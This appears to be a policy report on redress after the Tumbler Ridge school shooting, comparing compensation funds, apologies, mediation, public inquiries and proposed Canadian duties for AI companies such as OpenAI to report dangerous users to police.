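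The government finished the main reviews by the end of 2025. Answers to questions in the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), put the total paid at over €1.7 billion and the average at about €40,400 per parent. Some 60 percent received exactly €30,000, so the other 40 percent must have averaged about €56,000. In March 2026 the finance ministry was still working on claims for additional damage, meaning losses the main review did not cover.

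Money could not undo much of the harm. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Nobody can say how many would have stayed if the tax office had treated their parents lawfully. Marriages had also ended and families had lost their houses. The single payment per household created a new injustice, because divorced parents did not always share it, and the government had to add a €10,000 scheme for former partners.

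Officials also seem to have paid many people who were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated did not qualify. They were paid on the grounds that the tax office had stopped their benefits without a warning letter, but its records showed that it had sent many of them one. Politicians in charge of the scheme knew about the records and stopped staff from using them. NRC's sources said the politicians feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry replied that it could not give a reliable number without reviewing every file.

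If NRC is right, at least €600 million, about a third of the total, went to the wrong people. Officials had already disbelieved the victims, often over a missing document, and demanding more proof at the start would have put them through the same thing again. It was reasonable to believe parents when the records were unreliable, but much less reasonable to keep ignoring the records after officials had reason to trust them.

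Verifying claims would hardly be a problem in Tumbler Ridge, because the school knows who was there. It would be a serious problem for diffuse harm such as the Grok images, where a fund would have to choose between accepting thousands of unproven claims and turning many real victims away.

### Five forms of reparation

In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the Basic Principles on the right to a remedy and reparation. They were written for victims of gross human rights violations and serious war crimes, so they do not bind OpenAI. But they define victims as people who have suffered harm "individually or collectively", and they list five forms of redress, which together cover much more than a damages award does.

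| Form | What it means | A possible example in Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restoring victims' original situation as far as possible | A school that students are willing to enter |
| Compensation | Payment for harm and lost opportunities | Lifetime care for the girl with the brain injury |
| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal and social services | Counsellors who stay for years |
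| Satisfaction | Truth, public apologies and sanctions on those responsible | Publication of OpenAI's records on its June 2025 decision |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes that prevent further abuse | A binding rule on when companies must call the police |

Most programmes provide only some forms of reparation. *More than Money*, by the non-profit Impunity Watch and the international survivors' network INOVAS, says that governments usually stop at compensation because it is the easiest form to deliver and measure. The survivors who took part in the research thought recognition was at least as important as money, but most of them were active in victims' organisations and may care more about recognition than other survivors do.

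### Timbuktu and the question of who was harmed

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has had to decide whose interests count more directly than almost any other court. In 2012, armed groups linked to al-Qaeda controlled Timbuktu, an ancient city in Mali. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi organised attacks on ten religious and historic sites there, including the tombs of saints whom residents regarded as the city's protectors. The ICC convicted Al Mahdi of a war crime in 2016. The next year it set Al Mahdi's liability at €2.7 million and ordered different redress for different groups:

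| Who was harmed | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| People whose livelihoods depended entirely on the sites, and people whose ancestors' graves were damaged | Individual payments |
| The people of Timbuktu | Collective measures, which could include a memorial or ceremony |
| Mali | One symbolic euro |
| The international community | One symbolic euro, paid to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency |

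The judges thus accepted that the attack had harmed people all over the world, but did not make them compete with the city for money. American courts have tended to reject claims because the loss was widely shared, as they did with the Alaska Natives after the Exxon Valdez spill, but the ICC instead chose another kind of redress. Al Mahdi also apologised in court, and the judges ordered the court to publish a video excerpt of the apology because they considered it "genuine, categorical and empathetic", as UN News' *ICC orders former Mali Islamist to pay more than $3 million* (2017) reports.

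Someone who earned half their living from guiding pilgrims and half from farming did not depend entirely on the sites, so they would have had to rely on the collective measures rather than individual compensation. A less strict rule would have meant assessing thousands of partial losses with only €2.7 million to share.

The Trust Fund for Victims' *The Al Mahdi Case* describes what the city received. The Fund, which carries out the ICC's reparations orders, paid 1,687 people individually in 2024. By March 2026 it had completed 42 larger community measures, including a rebuilt mausoleum, two memorials, solar-powered boreholes, a museum extension and psychological support. Committees in eight of the city's neighbourhoods and one in Bamako, Mali's capital, chose 70 local projects, such as craft workshops and vegetable farms, for grants of up to about €9,900 each.

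The Trust Fund says that more than 70,000 people benefited. It ran the programme, so it is not a neutral judge, and its figure does not show how much each person benefited. The court's €2.7 million comes to less than €40 per person. The work ended almost 14 years after the attacks.

In April 2026, in a second case from Timbuktu, the ICC ordered €7.25 million in reparations for the crimes of Al Hassan, who took part in the same occupation. Split equally among the 65,202 potential victims, that would be about €111 each. According to Courthouse News, the judges thought individual awards would be "neither expeditious nor cost-effective" and chose mainly collective measures. The main limit of reparations that depend on a verdict is that they cover only victims of the crimes that led to the conviction, so people who suffered other abuses in the same period had no claim under the order.

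### Whether community programmes work

Governments can also set up reparations programmes without a verdict against anyone. Shannon Golden's brief on reparations, from the same series as Peters and Esala's review, uses a database of 73 such policies in 50 countries between 1977 and 2022. Only 29 percent include anything for a whole community. Of those, three-quarters offer symbolic measures such as memorials or apologies, and half provide social services. A third of all 73 policies have never paid anyone.

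Colombia has one of the largest reparations programmes. Its Victims' Law of 2011, passed during a long armed conflict, has provided benefits to more than a million people. It also offers reparations to communities. A community that qualifies works with officials to describe the damage and then agrees on a plan, which can include buildings, services, ceremonies and help for local organisations.

The law aimed to promote reconciliation, but the evidence is discouraging. Golden cites a 2017 evaluation by Pamina Firchow, which found no sign that reparations had improved reconciliation in communities and some signs that they had made tensions worse. Evaluations in other countries are mixed:

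- In Guatemala, some Indigenous Q'eqchi' victims felt guilty, as if they were accepting payment for the relatives they had lost.
- In Cyprus, an approach based on individual property claims added to mistrust between the two sides.
- In Chile, an experiment found that people who visited a museum about the dictatorship became more supportive of democracy.
- Staff who delivered services for the ICC's Trust Fund reported that survivors' well-being had improved, but staff are likely to think well of their own work.

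Tumbler Ridge does not have to reconcile with OpenAI, so a failure to achieve reconciliation matters less there. The risk of new tensions still applies, because any programme that has to decide who counts as a victim can set neighbours against each other.

Survivors also object that governments sometimes present ordinary public services as reparations. A state owes its citizens a clinic whether or not anyone has attacked them. If it builds one in a damaged town and calls it redress, survivors get only what the state already owed them. Impunity Watch and INOVAS report that survivors do not regard general development projects as true reparation. In the 2023 Ethiopian survey, 90 percent of respondents said that reparations that went only to communities would be unacceptable.

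The objection is strong, but it does not rule out clinics. Many people in Sierra Leone wanted clinics, schools and roads after the civil war, and people who have waited decades for a clinic may care more about getting one than about what the government calls it. A clinic seems to be real redress if residents chose it and would not otherwise have had it, and if it comes with a public statement of what happened and who was responsible.

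The objection applies differently when a company pays. OpenAI does not owe Tumbler Ridge a school, so paying for one would be a real cost to the company. But British Columbia owes the town a school and has already promised one, so OpenAI's money would mostly spare the province the expense.

### Who pays and who decides

In these cases, the money rarely came from a wrongdoer who felt the loss. American taxpayers financed the 9/11 fund, and the airlines contributed nothing to it. Al Mahdi had no money, so the Trust Fund relied on governments, including Canada's. The Dutch state paid for its own wrongdoing, but with its citizens' taxes. These schemes provided compensation, and in Timbuktu also acknowledgment, but the payments did little to hold wrongdoers accountable.

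OpenAI is different because it could afford to pay. Canada could compensate survivors first and then try to recover the money from the company. Families would have their money while Canada and OpenAI, which can both withstand a delay, disputed who was at fault. Governments could also require AI developers to finance a fund in advance. Either approach would be better for survivors than a voluntary payment on terms OpenAI had written.

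The administrator has to be independent of whoever caused the harm. Feinberg had enormous power, but he bore no responsibility for the attacks. The fund held 3,962 hearings, and Feinberg conducted 931 of them himself. Claimants could speak about the person they had lost without facing cross-examination, which is close to what many survivors of violence want from a court. The Dutch finance ministry, by contrast, was responsible for both the tax office and the compensation scheme, so parents had little reason to trust it. In Tumbler Ridge, neither OpenAI nor the province should run a fund, because both have their own conduct to defend.

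### Whether claimants give up the right to sue

The 9/11 fund required claimants to waive their right to sue. The waiver ended most disputes within three years, but it also removed the chance of a public finding, which some families wanted. The Dutch scheme let parents take €30,000 and ask for more, and the government spent five years reviewing their cases.

Feinberg suggested that the size of the payment should determine whether recipients must waive their right to sue. He proposed that a modest flat sum, such as $250,000, should come without a waiver, and that a fund requiring one should pay enough to make the exchange fair.

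A fund for Tumbler Ridge could pay in two stages. It could quickly pay a modest sum, with no conditions, to the bereaved, the injured and everyone who was in the school. Later it could offer a larger payment to people who agree to drop their claims for damages. They should still be able to demand OpenAI's documents, because the rest of the town needs that information too.

Community measures should not require a waiver. Most residents have no claim to give up, and the town council has no authority to give up the claims of those who do. If OpenAI offered to pay for a youth centre on condition that the lawsuits ended, residents might blame the families for blocking it.

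### How residents take part

Two-thirds of the 73 policies in the database involve no outreach to the affected communities, and at least 62 percent require victims to prove something, pay a fee or provide other information. Impunity Watch and INOVAS report that governments often consult survivors and then fail to carry out the plan, which leaves the survivors angrier than before. A town should therefore know how much money is available before anyone asks it how to spend the money.

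Timbuktu's neighbourhood committees are a promising model because residents chose specific projects within a fixed budget. The committees would need changes in a town of 2,400, where members would know every applicant and might have to turn down a grieving friend. It would be safer to have an outside administrator decide who qualifies for individual payments, using published rules and private hearings, while residents, including students, choose what the town gets as a whole.

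## Apologies, mediation and public inquiries

A compensation fund can pay survivors without anyone explaining what went wrong. People who want an acknowledgment or a full account of the causes can seek an apology, a mediated agreement or a public inquiry. So far Tumbler Ridge has received an apology and, according to the premier, gone through a failed mediation. It is still waiting for an official hearing.

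### What makes an apology work

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (2016), Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount divided apologies into six elements: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, a promise not to repeat the offence, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. They asked 755 people to judge apologies from a fictional job applicant who had once filed an incorrect tax return for a client. Apologies with more of the elements were generally rated more effective. Accepting responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair, and requesting forgiveness mattered least.

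Apologies also worked less well when the applicant had knowingly broken the rules than when they had not understood them. If the same is true for OpenAI, the same apology from Altman would mean less to the families if executives overruled their own investigators than if reviewers misjudged a hard case.

An apology that doesn't accept responsibility may be worse than none. The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement (*Apologies and Legal Settlement*, 2003). With no apology, 52 percent were inclined to accept. That rose to 73 percent when the cyclist apologised and took the blame, and fell to 35 percent when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. Each group had about 48 people, so the drop from 52 to 35 percent is about eight people and could be due to chance.

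Both studies used imaginary injuries, which are very different from losing a child. Evidence on real injuries comes from a hospital system in Michigan, which from the early 2000s investigated its own mistakes, explained them to patients, apologised, and offered compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, and it could not separate the effect of the apologies from the effects of the explanations and the money. But the hospital system did not make patients choose among the three, which seems close to what survivors ask for.

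### Whether an apology can be used in court

Lawyers often advise companies not to accept responsibility, because a plaintiff can quote the admission in court. Many governments have passed laws to reduce that risk. British Columbia's Apology Act (2006) bars courts from using apologies, including those that admit fault, as evidence of liability. California's law is narrower, protecting expressions of sympathy after an accident but not statements of fault. Federal courts apply their own rules of evidence, which contain no general protection for apologies. The families' lawyers may therefore be able to use Altman's letter in San Francisco but not in Vancouver, which gives OpenAI another small reason to prefer a Canadian court.

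These laws have a mixed record. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied malpractice claims against American doctors in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). After states passed apology laws, doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued, while the risk for surgeons did not change substantially. One possible reason is that apologies alert some patients to mistakes they would not otherwise have discovered. That risk hardly existed for OpenAI, because newspapers had already reported the banned account.

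### Altman's letter to the town

During a conference call on 5 March with O'Leary, Premier Eby, Mayor Krakowka and the premier's staff, Altman agreed to apologise. He also agreed to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting of dangerous uses of AI, and OpenAI confirmed both commitments that evening, CTV News reported. Eby said Krakowka would work with the company to keep its statements from retraumatising residents, according to CJME.

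The letter followed seven weeks later, on 23 April. Altman explained the delay in it: the three men had agreed that a public apology was necessary, but that the community needed time to grieve. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, from the town's local news site, reproduces the text, which can be compared with the six elements:

| Element | Altman's letter |
|---|---|
| Regret | "Deeply sorry", with condolences to the whole community |
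| Explanation | None |
| Responsibility | Admits that OpenAI did not alert police to the account it banned in June, but does not call that decision wrong or link it to the deaths |
| Promise not to repeat | A general commitment to work with governments on prevention |
| Offer of repair | None |
| Request for forgiveness | None |

The letter goes beyond sympathy, because Altman named a specific thing that OpenAI had failed to do. But it is weak on responsibility and does not mention repair, the two elements that mattered most in the experiments. Altman also left out the staff discussions, the second account and anything ChatGPT had written to the attacker. O'Leary had explained the decision to the federal AI minister eight weeks earlier, so the minister received a fuller explanation than the town did.

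There are good reasons to leave some of this out of a first letter. A bereaved parent might read an explanation of OpenAI's threshold as an excuse and an offer of money as an attempt to buy silence. But OpenAI could have sent the explanation and an offer later. In a September statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm" to those affected. Sharma was already preparing the suit that the province filed on 21 September, so this is one side's view, but OpenAI has not announced any payment to survivors or the town.

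Eby called the apology necessary, "yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families". He had already said on 5 March that no apology would be nearly enough, so his response reveals little about the letter. The District of Tumbler Ridge, the town's local government, neither accepted nor rejected the apology. It acknowledged that the letter might "evoke a range of emotions", encouraged people to take the time they needed, and declined to comment further.

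The District's restraint seems right. A council can receive an apology to the town, but it cannot accept one for a family whose child died. Cia Edmonds, whose daughter survived with a brain injury, publicly rejected the letter, but other parents may feel differently. News accounts of the March call do not mention any bereaved relatives taking part. An apology that two politicians negotiated with a chief executive may meet a government's needs better than the families'.

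### The mediation that failed

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides look for an agreement but cannot impose one. The mediator usually hears from both, then moves between them in separate rooms, carrying offers and pointing out weaknesses in each case. Either side can leave at any time. What they say is normally confidential and kept out of court, so an executive can speak more openly than in sworn testimony.

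The sides can also agree to things a judge would be unlikely to order. In Tumbler Ridge, the families could have asked to meet the people who made the decision in June 2025, or asked OpenAI to publish its records and support residents who had no claim.

When 30 more people sued in September, Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. He called on Altman "to be good to his word" so that the plaintiffs would not have to relive the attack, The Canadian Press reported. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment.

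The closest thing to a reply is a statement that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made before Eby's accusation. Kwon told NPR that OpenAI had approached the litigation with respect for the legal process and the families, and would "continue to engage in good faith with that process", Bond reported. "That process" seems to mean the litigation, and Kwon did not say whether OpenAI had left a mediation.

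Neither side has published what the other offered, who took part or why the talks ended. They may have ended because the two sides could not agree on what the claims were worth before the court decided where to hear them. At about the same time, OpenAI asked the judge to send the cases to British Columbia, where the bereaved parents could claim far less. If that was the obstacle, a ruling on where to hear the cases could lead the two sides to resume talks.

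Because mediation is confidential, the families could get a candid explanation and have to keep it from the rest of the town. Mediation would work better for the community if the parties agreed at the start on a public statement of facts and invited the District to discuss support for residents who are not suing.

### The argument over causes

Some people in British Columbia think OpenAI has received too much of the attention. On the day of the March call, Larry Neufeld, the Conservative who represents Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, said he saw a narrative in which "the focus is being moved away from the mental health component". He accepted that AI needed examining, but blamed the attack on the "complete and utter failure" of the province's mental health system. Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* (2026) reports that when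 Eby criticised Altman's letter in April, many people replied online that OpenAI was only one of the factors.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Neufeld's party opposes the government that runs the mental health system. The province and OpenAI have been opponents in a lawsuit since 21 September, and each benefits if the other gets more of the blame. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and Eby has acknowledged serious questions about both the guns and mental health care.

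A lawsuit is badly suited to an attack with several causes. Suppose that OpenAI, the police and the health system each had an independent 30 percent chance of preventing it. A plaintiff normally has to show that a defendant's care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so a suit against any one of the three would fail. Yet the chance that at least one of them would have prevented the attack is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, so their failures together probably caused the victims' deaths.

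These figures are invented, and the real chances would not be independent, because a call from OpenAI could have changed what the police did about the guns. That makes it even more important to examine the failures together. In the families' suits, the police and the health system will come up mainly in arguments about how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI. An inquiry could examine each in its own right.

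### What a public inquiry can do

British Columbia's cabinet can order an inquiry into any matter of public interest, alone or with another government. The B.C. government's *Ministry of Attorney General public inquiries* lists earlier inquiries into the police search for women missing from Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, the death of Robert Dziekanski, and safety at community events after the 2025 Lapu-Lapu Day festival attack.

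The cabinet appoints one or more commissioners and sets their terms of reference, which decide what they may examine. A commission that holds hearings can summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence under oath. People whose interests the findings may affect can apply to take part, often with their own lawyers. Groups that would help the commission do its work can also apply. A parent, a teachers' union and a gun-control group could all take part in the same hearing, though a court would probably let only the parent sue. The commissioners then publish a report that sets out the facts and recommends changes.

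Claire Rattée, the Conservative critic for mental health, said an inquiry would go beyond the facts of the deaths and assign blame, according to Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge investigation in final stages*. That is partly true, because the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1997, in a case about the contaminated blood inquiry, that commissioners may find misconduct but may not decide whether anyone is legally liable. Their findings do not bind courts, and governments do not have to carry out their recommendations.

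An inquiry can still have consequences. Dziekanski died in 2007 after RCMP officers used a Taser on him at Vancouver's airport, and prosecutors decided not to charge them. A retired judge, Thomas Braidwood, then held hearings and found that the officers' use of the Taser was unjustified and their accounts of it were not credible. The province appointed a special prosecutor, and courts eventually convicted two of the officers of perjury for their testimony to the inquiry.

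A provincial inquiry into Tumbler Ridge could examine what RCMP officers did, but the Supreme Court of Canada has held that provinces cannot investigate how the federal force manages itself. The inquiry also could not order OpenAI's executives in San Francisco to testify. In 1973 a federal court in San Francisco refused to make witnesses give evidence to a Manitoba commission of inquiry, and the appeals court agreed, because the commission advised a government and did not decide disputes. The US Supreme Court has since read the relevant law more generously, so a Canadian commission might succeed today.

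A joint inquiry by Ottawa and the province would close the first gap. The California lawsuits could help with the second, because a commission can read any documents they make public.

### Nova Scotia's Mass Casualty Commission

The closest Canadian precedent followed the attacks of 18 and 19 April 2020, when a gunman disguised as a police officer killed 22 people in rural Nova Scotia over about 13 hours. That July the federal and provincial governments announced a review that would have no power to compel testimony and would work mostly in private. The victims' families marched in protest, and within days the governments agreed to a joint public inquiry.

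The Mass Casualty Commission published its final report in March 2023, almost three years after the attacks. The commissioners found that the RCMP had missed warnings about the gunman for years. In 2011 another police force had circulated a tip that he had guns and wanted to kill an officer. A neighbour said she had told the RCMP in 2013 that he was violent toward his partner and had illegal weapons. The commissioners also criticised the RCMP for warning the public on Twitter during the attacks when it could have sent an emergency alert to people's phones. Their 130 recommendations covered policing, gun laws, violence against women and support for the bereaved.

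No lawsuit would have covered so much. A suit against the RCMP would have been about the force's own mistakes, and hardly anyone would have had reason to ask how gun smuggling from Maine and the treatment of abused women were connected to the attacks.

The commission's terms of reference required it to avoid causing further trauma. To protect some senior RCMP witnesses from distress, it let them testify without facing the families' lawyers directly. This reduced the chance families had wanted to question the people who had made the decisions, and many boycotted part of the hearings in protest.

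The commissioners knew that governments had ignored earlier reports on the RCMP, so they recommended a body to track the response to their own. Ottawa and Nova Scotia set up a monitoring committee in 2023 that reports publicly on progress, but it cannot make either government act. The most ambitious proposals are taking the longest to carry out. The commissioners wanted the RCMP to close its Saskatchewan training academy by 2032, with recruits taking a three-year degree instead. In 2025 the academy was still training recruits.

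British Columbia's follow-up relies on the government's reports of its own progress. The province published six updates on the 63 recommendations of the missing women inquiry, and five annual updates on the parts of a national inquiry's 231 Calls for Justice that concern it. A recommendation can be counted as "in progress" when a great deal of activity has changed very little. A body outside government, with bereaved families among its members, would be a better judge.

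### What a settlement missed in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt shows what an inquiry can add after a lawsuit ends. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated system to identify people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The system divided each person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

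Say someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the system would assume an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. If each dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents, it would calculate an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. The government then left it to the recipient to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before.

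The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A class action was settled in November 2020, just as the trial was due to begin. The government had already agreed to cancel the debts and refund about A$750 million, and added A$112 million in compensation, an average of under A$300 per person. It admitted no liability. The judge who approved the settlement, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a shameful chapter, but did not think the evidence showed that senior officials had known it was unlawful, observing that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

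A new government appointed a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, in 2022. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, took evidence from former ministers, officials and the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Holmes found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method would be unlawful without new legislation. She also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

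The commission could not award compensation, but the evidence it gathered made the victims' legal case much stronger. Their lawyers challenged the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. The first settlement had been small partly because the victims did not know what officials had known.

The Tumbler Ridge families could make the same mistake if they settled before seeing OpenAI's internal messages, and they might not be able to reopen their case. The Australian victims were able to reopen theirs because a public inquiry had uncovered new evidence, and because the government that had to pay was not the one that had run the scheme.

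That change of government also explains why there was an inquiry. The coalition that created Robodebt never ordered one, but the opposition promised one and then won the election. A government that may be partly to blame has good reason to delay an inquiry, and British Columbia's government is in that position over mental health care.

### What is under way in Tumbler Ridge

The province's list of public inquiries, last updated in June, includes none into the shooting. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, want one that covers government agencies and AI platforms, and two Green members of the legislature also support the idea, according to RED FM's *Calls grow for public inquiry into Tumbler Ridge mass murder* (2026). In Ottawa, the Conservative MPs Bob Zimmer and Frank Caputo have asked for a federal inquiry with regular progress reports and a one-year limit, as reported in Tumbler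 RidgeLines' *Continued calls for public enquiry*. Their questions include why the guns went back to the home, how the police responded and how investigators handled threats against victims' families. Eby has said that any inquiry must wait for the police.

The province has ordered a coroner's inquest, which is narrower. The chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced it on 3 March in BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). A jury of five to seven members of the public will hear evidence on all nine deaths, including the attacker's, and can recommend changes but cannot find fault. The scope is still broad for an inquest, covering mental health care in rural areas, how the attacker got the guns, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police. But Baidwan said he had no power to make OpenAI take part, Depner (2026) reports in *Focus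 on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*. He expects most businesses to cooperate because it is in their interest. OpenAI is less likely to, because it faces 37 lawsuits and the plaintiffs could quote whatever its witnesses said.

The jury's recommendations might resemble those from an unrelated case. In November 2026, a jury spent nine days examining the death of a 15-year-old boy from a gunshot wound in Surrey, near Vancouver, 21 months earlier. Several of the recommendations in BC Coroners Service's *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest* (2026) ask ministries and the health authority to "consider reviewing" something, such as whether emergency responders could see a patient's crisis plan. An agency could follow that advice fully without changing anything. Another inquest, announced by the BC Coroners Service (2026), began almost four years after the death. With similar delays,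 the hearing on Tumbler Ridge would start between late 2027 and early 2030.

The inquest had no date by late September because the police had not finished their investigation. Eby said in April that it was in its final stages. In July, B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026) reported that officers had reviewed more than 100 interviews but were still analysing devices and online accounts with the FBI, and had not ruled out charges. On 23 September the RCMP's commissioner, Mike Duheme, wrote that nobody could predict when the investigation would end. British Columbia's police watchdog opened a file in February to decide whether the case fell within its mandate.

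Duheme was answering five gun-control groups that had asked for basic facts about the weapons. Bronskill (2026) reports in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* that one of them, PolySeSouvient, accepted that police must protect an investigation but objected to using this as a "blanket reason" to withhold every verified fact. News organisations have gone to court for police records and received hundreds of heavily redacted pages, MacMahon and Holliday (2026) report in *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*. The public may therefore read the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, through the California lawsuits, before it learns which guns the police returned. That would shift the argument over causes toward OpenAI's role, regardless of the merits.

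Waiting for the police is reasonable if someone may face charges, since public testimony could damage a trial. Holding several proceedings at once could also force families to go through the same evidence repeatedly, a worry that iNFOnews reported when Baidwan announced the inquest. But Ottawa and the province could appoint a joint commission now and have it preserve records, consult families on the terms of reference and delay public hearings until the police finish. It could then take over the coroner's questions, so witnesses would testify only once.

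## Duties on AI developers to warn and report

Compensation cannot prevent another attack. The plaintiffs in Tumbler Ridge want it never to happen again, and that depends on what AI companies do when they find a dangerous user. So far OpenAI has decided for itself how to respond to such users. Governments could require AI companies to report threatening users to the police and, separately, to report their own failures to a regulator. Most of the debate in Canada has been about reporting to the police.

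### OpenAI's threshold before and after the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account, reviewers read the conversations, and managers decided that the case did not justify a call to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, described the rule as it stood soon afterwards. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer" the case to law enforcement. It did not refer users who threatened only themselves, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. The rules have since changed in several ways:

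| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user never mentions a target, means or time |
| If a case meets it | OpenAI "may refer" it | OpenAI says it notifies the police |
| Who judges | A small team trained on the company's rules | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
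| Contact with Canadian police | No dedicated channel | A direct point of contact, promised in February |

OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date of the looser criteria, so it is unclear how much of this is a response to the shooting. OpenAI also promised to review how sensitive its automated flags are and agreed to bring Canadian experts into the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

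Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said OpenAI would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. When BetaKit asked, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The review may be the most useful promise, because it is the only part of the reform that would find any other users who were in the same position as the attacker was in June 2025.

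The looser criteria do not obviously solve the problem with the word "imminent." The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date would have had trouble calling it imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for whether police should break down a door, but it is too strict for deciding whether an officer should visit a family and ask about guns. O'Leary maintains that OpenAI would now report the same account, yet the company's published wording still refers to imminent violence. Outsiders cannot tell from that wording which cases OpenAI would report, and the company can change its interpretation without telling anyone.

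British Columbia's premier, David Eby, makes a similar complaint. In CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*, he says a review by his staff suggested that OpenAI had better reporting standards than any similar company in Canada. But he argues that when reporting is optional, "that option to not report could be taken again". If his staff are right, a rule that bound only OpenAI would leave out the companies most likely to miss the next warning.

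### What British Columbia wants and what Ottawa has proposed

Within two weeks of the attack, Eby called for a legal reporting threshold, and in March he said the province would push for a federal "duty to report". Altman agreed to help make such a rule workable. Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, later asked Ottawa for Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, including clear thresholds for reporting credible risks, according to a B.C. government statement.

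The federal government's answer was the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June as the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). An earlier online harms bill, from 2024, had not become law by the time of the 2025 election, as the Lethbridge Herald (2026) recounts. The new bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and cover large chatbots as well as social media. Several of its provisions bear on a case like Tumbler Ridge:

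- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being on the other end.
- The company must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages violence.
- The Commission must publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP.
- The company must send the Commission its criteria for telling the police, if it has any, and the number of times it did so.

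The guidelines would apply where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This is far lower than OpenAI's threshold, because the wording does not mention imminence and Canadian courts take suspicion to require only a possibility rather than the probability needed for belief. The June 2025 account would very probably have met the guidelines' threshold.

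But the "should" is not binding, because the bill lists the sections a chatbot company must comply with, and the one on telling the RCMP is not among them. A company that ignored the guidelines would apparently face no penalty, although it would have to disclose its own criteria to the Commission. Under C-34, OpenAI's managers could have made the same decision in June 2025 without breaking any rule about reporting. They would have had to explain their general approach to a regulator, which is an improvement over having no such duty.

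British Columbia Attorney General Niki Sharma called Bill C-34 a promising step that still falls short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had requested, according to a statement from the Government of British Columbia. In September, she asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Code needs no change. He expected C-34 to make such cases easier to argue in court because it would set out AI companies' legal duties.

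As of 5 December the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the minister can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. Once the bill passes, the cabinet must still bring it into force and decide how many users a chatbot must have to be regulated, and the new Commission must write its guidelines. Tumbler Ridge could easily wait more than two years after the attack for even the non-binding version.

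### A worked example of false alarms

Governments hesitate to require reports partly because, when a danger is very rare, even excellent screening flags mostly harmless people.

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in a country, and 20 of them will attempt a deadly attack within a year. The company's software flags 18 of the 20. It also flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or about 20,000 people, including novelists, angry teenagers and people who are joking. Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations and decide whom to report. The outcome depends on where the company sets the threshold:

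| Threshold | Dangerous users reported | Innocent users reported | Dangerous users missed | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 100 | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| Middle | 12 | 500 | 8 | 1 in 43 |
| Loose | 15 | 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 134 |

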